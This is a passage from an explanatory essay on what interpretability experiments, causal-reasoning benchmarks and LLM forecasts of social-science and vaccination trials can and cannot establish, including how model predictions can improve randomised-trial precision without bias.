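*PhyRubric* reports that videos scored low mainly because many did not show the requested event properly. Among videos whose physics could be judged, 53% contained no violation and 41% contained a fundamental one, with few in between. Older scoring methods gave high marks for physics to videos that left out the event, because there was no event to get wrong. Open models left it out in 20% to 45% of cases, compared with 6% for Seedance 2.5 and 9% for Veo 3.1.

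Automated scores for physics warrant some caution because the models that judge the videos are unreliable too. In *Principia*'s tests, the best vision-language model told physically consistent videos from inconsistent ones only 67% of the time, and most did little better than chance.

A generator that never broke a physical law could still give wrong answers about a particular intervention, just as conservation of momentum did not determine the speed of each colliding puck. To find out how far a particular block will slide when pushed, someone has to know the friction or push the block.

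## What do experiments inside a network establish?

Researchers can experiment on a neural network far more freely than on a physical block. They know every parameter, can measure every activation exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly. Yet they usually cannot explain how the network does its task, because training produced the parameters and nobody chose them to mean anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as a strange position for a scientist. A claim about what a component does is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing, as it would be in biology.

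### Reading, removing and swapping activations

Suppose a network reads a film review and predicts whether the reviewer recommends the film. Researchers want to know whether it uses the review's *sentiment*, meaning how positive or negative the writing is. Unknown to them, two activations, p and q, are both 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, and the network predicts a recommendation if either of them is 1. The researchers have three common tools:

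- **Probe.** They record the network's activations on many reviews that people have labelled as positive or negative, then train a simple predictor to recover the labels. A probe that reads p is always right. It would be just as accurate if the network ignored p.
- **Ablation.** They fix an activation at zero, or at its average value, and see what changes. Setting p to 0 on a positive review changes nothing, because q is still 1. Setting only q to 0 changes nothing either, but setting both to 0 removes the recommendation.
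- **Interchange intervention.** They run the network on a positive review and record p. Then they run it on a negative review, replace p with the recorded value, and let the network finish. It now predicts a recommendation.

Someone who ablated one activation at a time would conclude that neither p nor q matters, while someone who only swapped p might conclude that they had found the sentiment mechanism. Joshi and colleagues warn particularly against the second mistake. A swap can show that a component is sufficient to change the output, but the component may not be necessary, and others may be able to change the output too.

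Setting an activation to zero may give it a value it never has in normal use. Interchange interventions avoid this by using values that the network produces, but the combination of values can still be artificial. In this network, p = 1 and q = 0 occur together only when someone makes the swap.

### Comparing a network with a simpler model

*Causal abstraction* tests a whole explanation of a network, rather than one component, by comparing the network with a simpler causal model under matching interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The network receives two pairs of pictures and should answer "yes" if the pictures match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. The simple model compares the pictures in the first pair, compares those in the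 second, and then checks whether the two results agree.

Here is a simplified version of their network. Each picture is a 0 or a 1, and four activations hold max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). The network adds the first two, adds the last two, and answers "yes" if the sums are equal. The hypothesis is that the first two activations stand for the simple model's first comparison. To test it:

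1. Run the network on 1, 1 and 1, 0. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on another input whose first pair is 1, 0, and record the first two activations, which are 1 and 0.
3. Repeat the first run with those two values swapped in. Both sums are now 1, and the answer becomes "yes".
4. In the simple model, change the result of the first comparison to "different". Its answer also becomes "yes".

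*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the two answers agree. A perfect score on every possible swap requires much more than matching outputs, because a network could match the outputs by memorising the 16 correct answers without comparing any pictures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise distinguish an explanation that gives the network's outputs from one that also matches its intermediate steps.

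Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In 2024, Geiger and others studied a network trained on the task and found no group of activations that corresponded to either comparison. They found a match only after rotating the coordinates of a layer, much as rotating brightness and colour recovers the red and blue lights of the lantern described earlier. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, trains the rotation until swaps in the new coordinates produce the outputs that the simple model predicts.

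*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one such map can connect the same network to the same simple model. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. To show this, researchers must also assign each variable its own separate part of the network, as in the example above.

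### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known experiments of this kind used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, without the rules or the board. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Othello has four possible opening moves, and removing every game that began with a particular one of them from the training data raised the error rate only to 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

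The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Two-layer probes were wrong on 1.7% at the best layer of the trained network, but on at least 25% in an untrained network.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by editing its activations. They chose one disc and adjusted the activations, layer by layer, until the probe classified the disc as the opposite colour. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

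This is strong evidence that the decoded board affects the network's predictions. The researchers had trained the probe only to read the board, so nothing in its training ensured that an edit would produce the right moves. The unreachable boards also make it unlikely that the network was recalling positions from its training games.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later found a simpler, linear description. Linear probes trained to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for linear probes of black and white. The probes of black and white did worse because "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and no fixed weighted sum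 of activations can make that switch. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed direction to the activations, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board was. In those cases, the network could hardly have been working out the moves from the complete board. Yet editing the board representation changed late-game predictions, with only 0.11 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits, including simpler ones that work when few squares are empty. The edits therefore show that the board representation influences the predicted moves, but not that every prediction depends on it.

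Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that matched features to the board without labelled examples. This makes it less likely that the original result was specific to one network, although it is evidence about what the networks encode rather than what they use.

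Yehezkel Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, 2025) studied networks trained on Othello and chess games that people had played to win, then tested them on random legal moves. They interpreted *attention*, the mechanism that weighs earlier items in a sequence, as encoding a causal structure over the moves. A network was likely to choose a legal move when this structure was clear, and when it chose an illegal move, the network also failed to capture a structure. A score of how clear the structure is might therefore warn users when a prediction is unreliable. But this is a correlation across games, and an unfamiliar sequence could blur the attention pattern and separately cause the illegal move. Changing the structure directly would test whether it produces the legal moves.

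None of this contradicts the finding by Vafa and colleagues, which was about what such networks rely on when they learn a new task.

### Which claims does each method support?

Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence at one level of Pearl's hierarchy does not justify claims at a higher one. They apply this argument to three popular methods. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that represents activations as combinations of a few *features* from a large learned dictionary. *Automatic description* uses a language model to describe what makes a feature active. *Circuit discovery* is the search for a small part of the network that carries out a behaviour.

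| Method | What researchers would like to conclude | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The features are a unique set of concepts | The features reconstruct the activations using few at a time, but other sets might do so too |
| Automatic description | The feature is the concept named in the description | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text |
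| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the prompts tested |

The first two rows contain observational evidence and the third interventional, but Joshi and colleagues think the usual conclusions often need counterfactual evidence.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature in the film-review network, and a language model describes it as "positive sentiment". If 90% of the comedies in the data get good reviews and 90% of the horror films get bad ones, a feature that responds only to comedies will match the description 90% of the time. Adding the feature to the activations might also make the network predict more recommendations. That would be interventional evidence that the feature affects the prediction, but the effect might occur because the network associates comedies with praise. To tell whether the feature represents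 sentiment or genre, researchers need reviews in which the two vary independently, such as enthusiastic reviews of horror films.

A high score for the description is not much reassurance either. Joshi and colleagues cite work showing that such scores can be high even for networks with random parameters. They also mention edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of text.

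How precisely researchers need to identify a feature depends on what they want to do with it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting texts into two classes can work even if the recovered features are linear mixtures of the real ones. Steering a model's tone may only require separating a group of related concepts from everything else. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the individual concepts.

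They also describe counterfactual claims about networks as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic when the change is fully specified. If the network always gives the same output for the same input, someone can find out whether it would have recommended this film had p been 0 by setting p to 0 and running the network. It is harder to find out whether it would have recommended the film "had it taken the review to be negative", because the answer depends on which activations count as taking a review to be negative.

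### How many explanations fit one network?

A researcher could do all these tests correctly and still find more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or check for each of the two acceptable combinations separately.

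The researchers tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits averaged 536 consistent interpretations each of their neurons as logical steps, which gives more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be implemented. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

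The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to about four tasks. Small networks with simple tasks may therefore exaggerate the problem of multiple explanations, since they have spare capacity and few distinct inputs to constrain an explanation. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

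Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more sweeping result about causal abstraction. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, or similar linear maps, between a network's activations and the variables of a simple model. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if any reversible map is allowed. Their theorem assumes that:

- there are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text;
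- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order;
- the network gives the right answers on the task.

Under these conditions, every algorithm that solves the task is a perfect abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions use values that arise from real inputs. The activations at each layer identify the input exactly, so a complicated enough map can calculate any variable in the algorithm from them. After a swap, the map can produce activations that make the rest of the network give the required output, and the researcher then attributes the map's computation to the network.

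This also happened in an experiment where language models had to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. A powerful nonlinear map matched the algorithm perfectly to models with random parameters, although those models could not do the task at all. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task.

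The danger is greatest when researchers fit the map to the outputs they want a swap to produce. Li and colleagues fitted their Othello probe only to the board, so their edits were a more independent test. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps also failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

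### Is a useful explanation enough?

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control a network. They compare competing explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Joshi and colleagues discuss a related proposal by Nanda and others to judge interpretability research by its success on practical tasks chosen to stand in for the final goal.

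Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass that task but fail at the real goal. For example, a probe that detects genre rather than sentiment passes a test on ordinary film reviews but fails when critics love a horror film. This objection is persuasive when people will use the explanation in new conditions, as they usually will in safety work. It has less force when every surviving explanation gives the same answer for the intended use, because the ambiguity is then harmless.

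Geiger and colleagues reply to Sutter and colleagues' theorem. They accept that, if any map is allowed, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task in a minimal sense, because the map would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network, because they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. For example, if a child solves the picture task by comparing pairs, and can tell up from down, the child should also solve it with arrows. If the child failed, that would suggest that the explanation was wrong or applied only to the original pictures.

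They cite a 2025 study as evidence that this works for language models. Huang and others located causal variables using only linear maps, and the results helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task. In one task, a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variants change the currency.

This is a better answer than requiring linear maps, because some networks store information nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, though they know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable that way. Researchers can test any map by holding out a whole category of inputs, such as new names or currencies, and checking whether swaps still work on it. Passing would not prove that the explanation is unique, but the test would rule out many maps that merely fit the examples.

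Méloux and colleagues also consider stricter standards. Choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an alternative explanation. They find it more promising to require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

### Following an edit through a world model

Most of these experiments measure an edit's immediate effect on the output. A world model that predicts many steps ahead also carries the edit forward, and the edit's location can change. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, studied this in a recurrent network, which updates an internal state at each step. The network uses a state of 192 numbers to track two simulated objects. In earlier work, they had found that a single edit along four fixed directions in this state could change an object's velocity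 and redirect the next 12 predicted steps.

Chen and Liu found that, in three separately trained copies of the network, only 1% to 14% of the edit's effect on the state (measured by squared size) remained in those four directions after one step. But when they calculated how the network's dynamics would change the four directions over time, the resulting directions captured 87% to 97% of the effect after one step and 88% to 98% after twelve. When they restarted the network from the state this calculation predicted, much of the edit's influence on later predictions remained.

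The result complicates claims about where a network stores information. Someone who found velocity in those four directions and looked there again one step later would miss most of the change. The rest of the state helps to carry the change forward, so the success of a four-number edit does not show that the network stores only four numbers about the scene. The calculation is also a local approximation, and it left substantial errors in a separate test with the full-sized edit.

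The edit's target was the prediction the network itself made after observing a different velocity. The experiment therefore tests whether the edit makes the network behave as if the object were moving at that velocity, not whether a real object would follow the predicted path.

### Using a belief and having a true one

Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that an internal state represents some property of the world: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. Probes test the first condition, and swaps and edits test the second. Neither kind of test can show that a representation is accurate, because a state can meet both conditions and still be wrong.

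In the Othello experiments, the edits made the network's record of the board false. The network predicted moves that would have been legal if a white disc had been black, although the disc in the actual game was still white. This showed that the network used its record whether or not it was accurate. The same edits could have worked equally well if the record had already been wrong about a disc before the edits.

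Even calling something a mistake requires a standard from outside the network. Suppose a network compares pictures correctly except for one pair, which it always treats as matching. Geiger and colleagues point out that an algorithm with this exception built in would fit the network better than a simpler algorithm without it. We say the network misrepresents the pair because we prefer the simpler algorithm or because we have looked at the pictures.

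The same gap exists for beliefs about causes. Suppose a network has learned from passive records of a type-B box. Swaps could show, for every input and every reasonable map, that the network relies on the lamp to predict the sound, but they would not show whether the lamp affects the buzzer. Li and colleagues could check their network's board with a short program that applies the rules of Othello. Nobody has such a program for an unfamiliar box, so someone has to press the switch to find out whether the lamp affects the buzzer.

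## How well do models predict the results of experiments they have not seen?

Language models learn passively, by predicting text, but the text includes clinical trials, product tests, repair manuals and people's accounts of things they tried at home. A model might learn whether the lamp affects the buzzer without pressing the switch itself, if it has read an engineer's note reporting that a hundred presses made no difference to the buzzer.

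Text can state the causal assumptions that passive data otherwise lack, which *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) describes as a possible loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem. For example, countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates, with a correlation of 0.79. A model fitted only to those two variables can't be used to determine whether chocolate helps people win prizes, but a language model's training text probably includes the explanation that rich countries have more of both.

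### Recalling a causal fact and deriving a new one

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is because its training text linked the question with the answer. They call such a model a "causal parrot", since it repeats causal knowledge that other people worked out. The conjecture would explain why models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, because a model can learn false causal statements from text as easily as true ones. The paper's tests suggested that the models of 2023 were weak even at repeating causal knowledge.

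Where a causal belief came from doesn't determine whether it is true. Most people, like models, know about the effects of smoking from reading rather than from running trials. Zečević and colleagues largely accept this, since they count a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, whatever the source. The origin matters more when nobody has written the answer down. A model then has to deduce the answer from stated assumptions, as in the earlier calculation of the lamp's effect when the voltage was the only common cause, or extrapolate from similar experiments. Extrapolation is riskier because the new case may differ in a way that matters.

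### Benchmarks for causal reasoning

The best-known test of deduction is CLadder, which Jin and others released in 2023. A program generates yes-or-no questions about all three kinds of causal claim. Each question describes a causal graph and gives some probabilities, and the program calculates the correct answer. Early models scored slightly above chance, while current reasoning models regularly score above 90%.

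*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that this improvement is poor evidence of causal reasoning. Many questions about average effects give the chance of the outcome with and without the treatment, then ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the graph. A random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, reached 87% across all question types using only superficial features of the text.

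The voltage example shows why the shortcut works. Comparing lamp-on and lamp-off rounds directly exaggerates the lamp's effect but gets its direction right, which is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. The shortcut would fail on the invented drug described earlier. People with a natural resistance mostly took that drug, so those who took it survived more often, even though giving it to everyone would lower survival. A benchmark of such cases would be much harder to pass by comparing two numbers.

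Clarke and colleagues also trained four open models on CLadder questions. The models had probably seen little or none of this material before, and initially scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. A model with 3 billion parameters improved about as fast as one with 32 billion, which suggests that they were learning a few surface patterns rather than learning to reason.

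When the researchers deleted the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions, the answers were no longer determined, yet the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely saw CLadder data in training and learned its patterns, but nobody outside the companies can check this. A model that can reason might also guess the missing graph from the names of the variables, or notice that the raw comparison is usually right. The deletions therefore show that a model can score high without causal reasoning, but not that these models are incapable of it. High-scoring models failed to beat chance on CounterBench, a similar benchmark, which is more direct evidence against their ability to reason causally.

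Counterfactual questions remain harder than questions about identifying causes. *METER* (2026) tests both kinds of causal reasoning about a given context. People scored 95.8% on identifying causes and 91.0% on counterfactuals. Models' scores typically fell much more, and the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-Thinking answered 72.5% of the counterfactual questions correctly.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, gave models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1%. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. Half of the score depends on whether the answer's text supports each causal link in it, and half on whether the answer covers the points in a rubric. The score does not measure whether the consequences would have followed, which no data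 could settle.

### Forecasting survey experiments

New experiments are a better test of extrapolation, because predictions can be checked against observed results. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to forecast the results of survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message, others read a different one or none, and everyone then answers the same question.

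The researchers gave GPT-4 the message, the question and a description of an imaginary American, and asked how that person would respond. They repeated this for many imaginary people, with and without the message. The predicted effect was the difference between the two average answers. These predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85.

The final version of the study, led by Ashokkumar and published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 70 experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions again correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. The correlation was also high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 can't simply have memorized their results. Its training data presumably described many similar experiments, and the high correlation is good evidence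 that training on such descriptions can support predictions about new experiments.

However, the predicted effects were much too large, about twice the real size according to a commentary on the study by Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology. Suppose four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is 1 even though every prediction is double the true effect, because multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. A campaign could rely on this model to choose a message, but not to judge whether the message is worth its cost, because the model overstates the effect.

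Researchers who plan a trial using a predicted effect twice as large as the real one will recruit too few participants, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many. If they recruit enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect, and the real effect is 2 points, their chance of detecting it is only about 29%.

A constant factor of two would be easy to correct, but a high correlation doesn't even guarantee that the ranking within each experiment is right. Suppose two experiments each test three messages.

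| | Real effects | Predicted effects |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment on an unfamiliar topic | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 |
| Experiment on a familiar topic | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

The correlation across all six effects is 0.95 because the model correctly predicts that people change their minds more easily about unfamiliar topics. But it ranks the messages within each experiment in exactly the wrong order, so someone choosing between messages on a single topic would do better to pick at random.

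GPT-4 did better than this invented model, since it could often distinguish stronger interventions from weaker ones. But its correlations were lower in a second collection, which had 606 effects from 15 *megastudies*, or studies that compare many interventions at once. One reason may be that interventions within a megastudy usually target the same outcome, so recognizing easy topics helps less. The task is also hard for people, and GPT-4 was about as accurate there as pooled expert forecasts. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones gave better results than using either alone, so their errors must have partly differed.

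Accuracy also depends on the kind of effect the model predicts. *The AI interviewer* describes a study in which Cui and others used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The simulations reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where one factor changes the effect of another. A doctor or policymaker needs to know about interactions to tell who a treatment works for.

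### Forecasting economic field experiments

Field experiments change something in people's ordinary lives, such as their wages or their children's schooling, and are harder to describe in a prompt. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a GPT model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, the model received a description of the experiment and chose between three statements: the real conclusion, its reverse, and that there was no relationship. For example, the statements might be that housing vouchers lower employment, raise it or make no difference to it.

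The model's predictions were correct 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because journals tend to publish experiments that found an effect, often in the direction common sense would suggest. A fairer comparison would be with economists, or with a rule that always picks the most obvious direction. The papers date from 2000 to 2024, so many of them could have been in the model's training data. Chen and colleagues separately checked papers from 2024 for signs of memorisation.

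When asked the same question several times, the model usually gave the same answer. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Taking the most common of several answers would therefore correct few of its mistakes, and consistency does not show that an answer is correct. Many of the failures involved ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

The test covered only the direction of effects. When a conclusion gave a figure, such as a 30% rise in income from job training, the researchers removed it, because earlier work had found magnitudes hard to predict. Chen and colleagues modelled their method on a neuroscience study in which language models identified the real outcomes 81% of the time and human experts 63%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*.

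### Vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden

These studies pooled results across many experiments, but a researcher planning a trial needs a forecast for one intervention in one population. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) examined two trials that tried to increase vaccination against COVID-19. In rural Ghana, the trial assigned each village a health message, an offer of about $3 or $10 for getting vaccinated, or an unrelated video. In Sweden, individuals received an offer of about $24 or one of several nudges. Both trials used official records to determine who was vaccinated, so they did not rely on what people said.

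The researchers simulated the participants with GPT-4o and four smaller open models (two OLMo 2 and two Qwen3). They also fine-tuned the open models in three ways: on records from related trials and surveys, on a pilot sample of a fifth of the trial, or on the related records and then the pilot. They compared every forecast with the held-out 60% of participants. The table gives the change in the vaccination rate in percentage points, with a range where the result covers the four open models.

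| | Payment in Sweden | Small payment in Ghana | Large payment in Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back participants | 4.7 | 13.3 | 11.2 |
| Open models as released | 0.2 to 8.4 | −39.2 to 11.2 | −36.1 to 9.5 |
| GPT-4o as released | 4.2 | −5.5 | −3.9 |
| Open models trained on related studies | −5.0 to 45.1 | −13.0 to 13.5 | −14.8 to 11.3 |
| Open models trained on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 6.6 | −5.4 to 3.4 |
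| Open models trained on related studies, then the pilot | 0.9 to 4.1 | 3.5 to 10.7 | −1.6 to 5.3 |
| Pilot alone, without a model | 2.6 | 22.4 | −6.9 |

The released open models misjudged the vaccination rate by up to 75 percentage points in Sweden and 57 in Ghana. GPT-4o was off by 47 to 72 points in Ghana. One released model got the Swedish effects roughly right, but only because it predicted that about 2% of people would be vaccinated whatever anyone offered them.

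A few forecasts were good, but the models might have memorized the results in training. GPT-4o forecast an effect of 4.2 points for the Swedish payment, which is closer to the figure in the published paper than to the 4.7 points among the held-back participants. The larger Qwen3 model came within 3 points of the effect of the small payment in Ghana, both as released and after training on related studies. GPT-4o and Qwen3 both came out after the trials' results, and their training data are secret. OLMo 2's training data are public and include the Swedish paper, yet its forecasts did not reproduce the results, so including a finding in the training data does not guarantee that a model's forecasts will reflect it.

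Training on related studies failed partly because the models learned to react to the wording of the offer. In three of the four models, wording accounted for 61% to 72% of the variation in predictions, compared with 0.2% of the variation in what people did. The studies also provided little useful evidence about cash incentives. Only two of the cash incentives had data on actual vaccinations. One had raised uptake by one percentage point, and a labelling error made the other appear to lower it.

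After training on the pilot, the models predicted most vaccination rates within the margin of chance, but they were mostly copying the pilot, including its accidental features. In Ghana, they memorised which of the pilot villages had high vaccination rates, which helped little in predicting rates in other villages. A forecaster who always predicted no effect would have done about as well in Sweden and not detectably worse in Ghana.

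The trials measure effects imprecisely, so even a forecaster who knew the true effects could appear to be wrong by many points. In Ghana, the large payment's estimated effect of 11.2 points is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it drops to about zero when another fifth of the trial is included. This imprecision could make a moderately good model look inaccurate, but it can't explain an error of 75 points in a vaccination rate or a predicted effect of 45 points for the Swedish payment.

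Several differences could explain why GPT-4 did so much better in the American surveys. Those experiments mostly used text to change attitudes, and a great deal of text records how Americans react to text, but much less covers whether people in a particular Ghanaian village will go to a clinic. The correlation also summarises hundreds of effects, so it can be high even if some individual forecasts are very bad. Batistoni and colleagues studied only two trials and one kind of behaviour, and did not test the strongest models available by late 2026, which may do better.

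### Checking the effect rather than the resemblance

According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers have little consensus on how to show that simulated participants are valid substitutes for real ones. The vaccination study gives a strong reason not to judge them by how closely they resemble people. If a forecast of individual decisions misses a 5-point treatment effect entirely, its average squared error rises by only about 0.002, because almost all of the score depends on predicting who would get vaccinated anyway. In Sweden, the models that best predicted individuals still underestimated the effect of the payment.

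Batistoni and colleagues point to the same problem in biology. Predictors of protein interactions look far better when each test pair shares a protein with the training data than when both proteins are new. Large models trained on data from millions of single cells do not beat simple baselines on new tasks without further training on those tasks. A simple baseline for predicting the effect of switching off two genes at once, for example, is the sum of the effects of switching off each alone. If a model can't beat this sum, there is no evidence that it has learned how the genes interact, even if its predictions correlate well with the results.

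The paper cites evidence that machine learning is on average no better than logistic regression at clinical prediction. This evidence concerns predicting who will become ill or recover, so it doesn't settle how well models predict the effects of treatments.

### Using predictions inside a trial without trusting them

Even poor predictions can safely contribute to a randomised trial if researchers use them in the right way. The idea is to subtract a prediction from each participant's outcome, then compare the treated and untreated groups on what is left. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, use this estimate of the average effect:

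τ̂ = (1/N) Σ_i [ Z_i (Y_i − m_i)/p − (1 − Z_i)(Y_i − m_i)/(1 − p) ]

N is the number of participants, Y_i is participant i's outcome, and m_i is the prediction for that participant. Z_i is 1 if the participant received the treatment and 0 if not, and everyone has the same chance p of receiving it. If p is one half and exactly half of the participants receive the treatment, the formula is the difference between the two groups' averages of Y_i − m_i.

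Suppose four patients would have health scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 without a treatment, and the treatment adds 5 to each. Researchers pick two of the four at random to receive it. There are six possible pairs, so the trial has six possible results:

| Predictions subtracted | The six possible results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | −15, −5, 5, 5, 15, 25 | 5 |
| 12, 18, 33, 37 | 0, 4, 5, 5, 6, 10 | 5 |
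| 40, 30, 20, 10 | −35, −15, 5, 5, 25, 45 | 5 |

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over the possible group assignments is the true effect of 5, however wrong the predictions are. Each patient is equally likely to be in either group, so on average the same amount is subtracted from both groups. Good predictions bring the possible estimates closer together by removing differences between patients that have nothing to do with the treatment. Bad predictions can spread the estimates out, though adding 1,000 to every prediction would leave each estimate the same.

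Researchers can guard against bad predictions by using the trial's own data to determine how much weight to give them. The predictions in the last row are in exactly the wrong order, but with a weight of −1 they would remove all the differences between patients and be as useful as perfect ones. Predictions unrelated to the outcome would get a weight near zero. Lowe and colleagues use the language model's output as one more input to a statistical model fitted to the trial, and ensure that each participant's prediction does not depend on their own treatment assignment.

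Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, choose the weight separately for different kinds of participant. To estimate the average outcome under a treatment, they start with a standard estimate and add this term for each person:

(1 − D/e) × (language model's prediction − average prediction for similar people) × weight

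D is 1 if the person received the treatment and 0 otherwise, and e is the probability of receiving it. If a fair coin decides who receives the treatment, the first factor is −1 for people who received it and +1 for everyone else, so it averages zero whatever the language model predicted. The weight is the covariance between predictions and real outcomes among similar people, divided by the variance of the predictions. Ruan and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as the standard one.

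The method was tested on a trial of mobile apps for depression in which participants had also written about themselves. It gave narrower margins of error and detected effects in some subgroups, such as Hispanic women, that other methods had missed. This alone does not show that the subgroup effects are real, because the true effects are unknown.

The protection holds only if the predictions do not depend on who got the treatment. If a model had already seen the trial's results, it might predict 15 rather than 10 for a treated patient, and subtracting the prediction would remove the effect the researchers wanted to measure. The protection also depends on randomisation. In ordinary records where a hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome, the groups differ from the start, and subtracting a language model's predictions does not generally fix this.

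### How much precision the predictions add

Lowe and colleagues' largest gain came from a trial that tested whether making some scientific papers free to read increased their citations. They analysed 1,248 papers from five journals, using the small model GPT-4o mini. In one setting, its predictions improved precision as much as enlarging the sample by nearly 50% would have. Most of the benefit came from using the model to turn the papers' abstracts into numbers that a statistical method could use.

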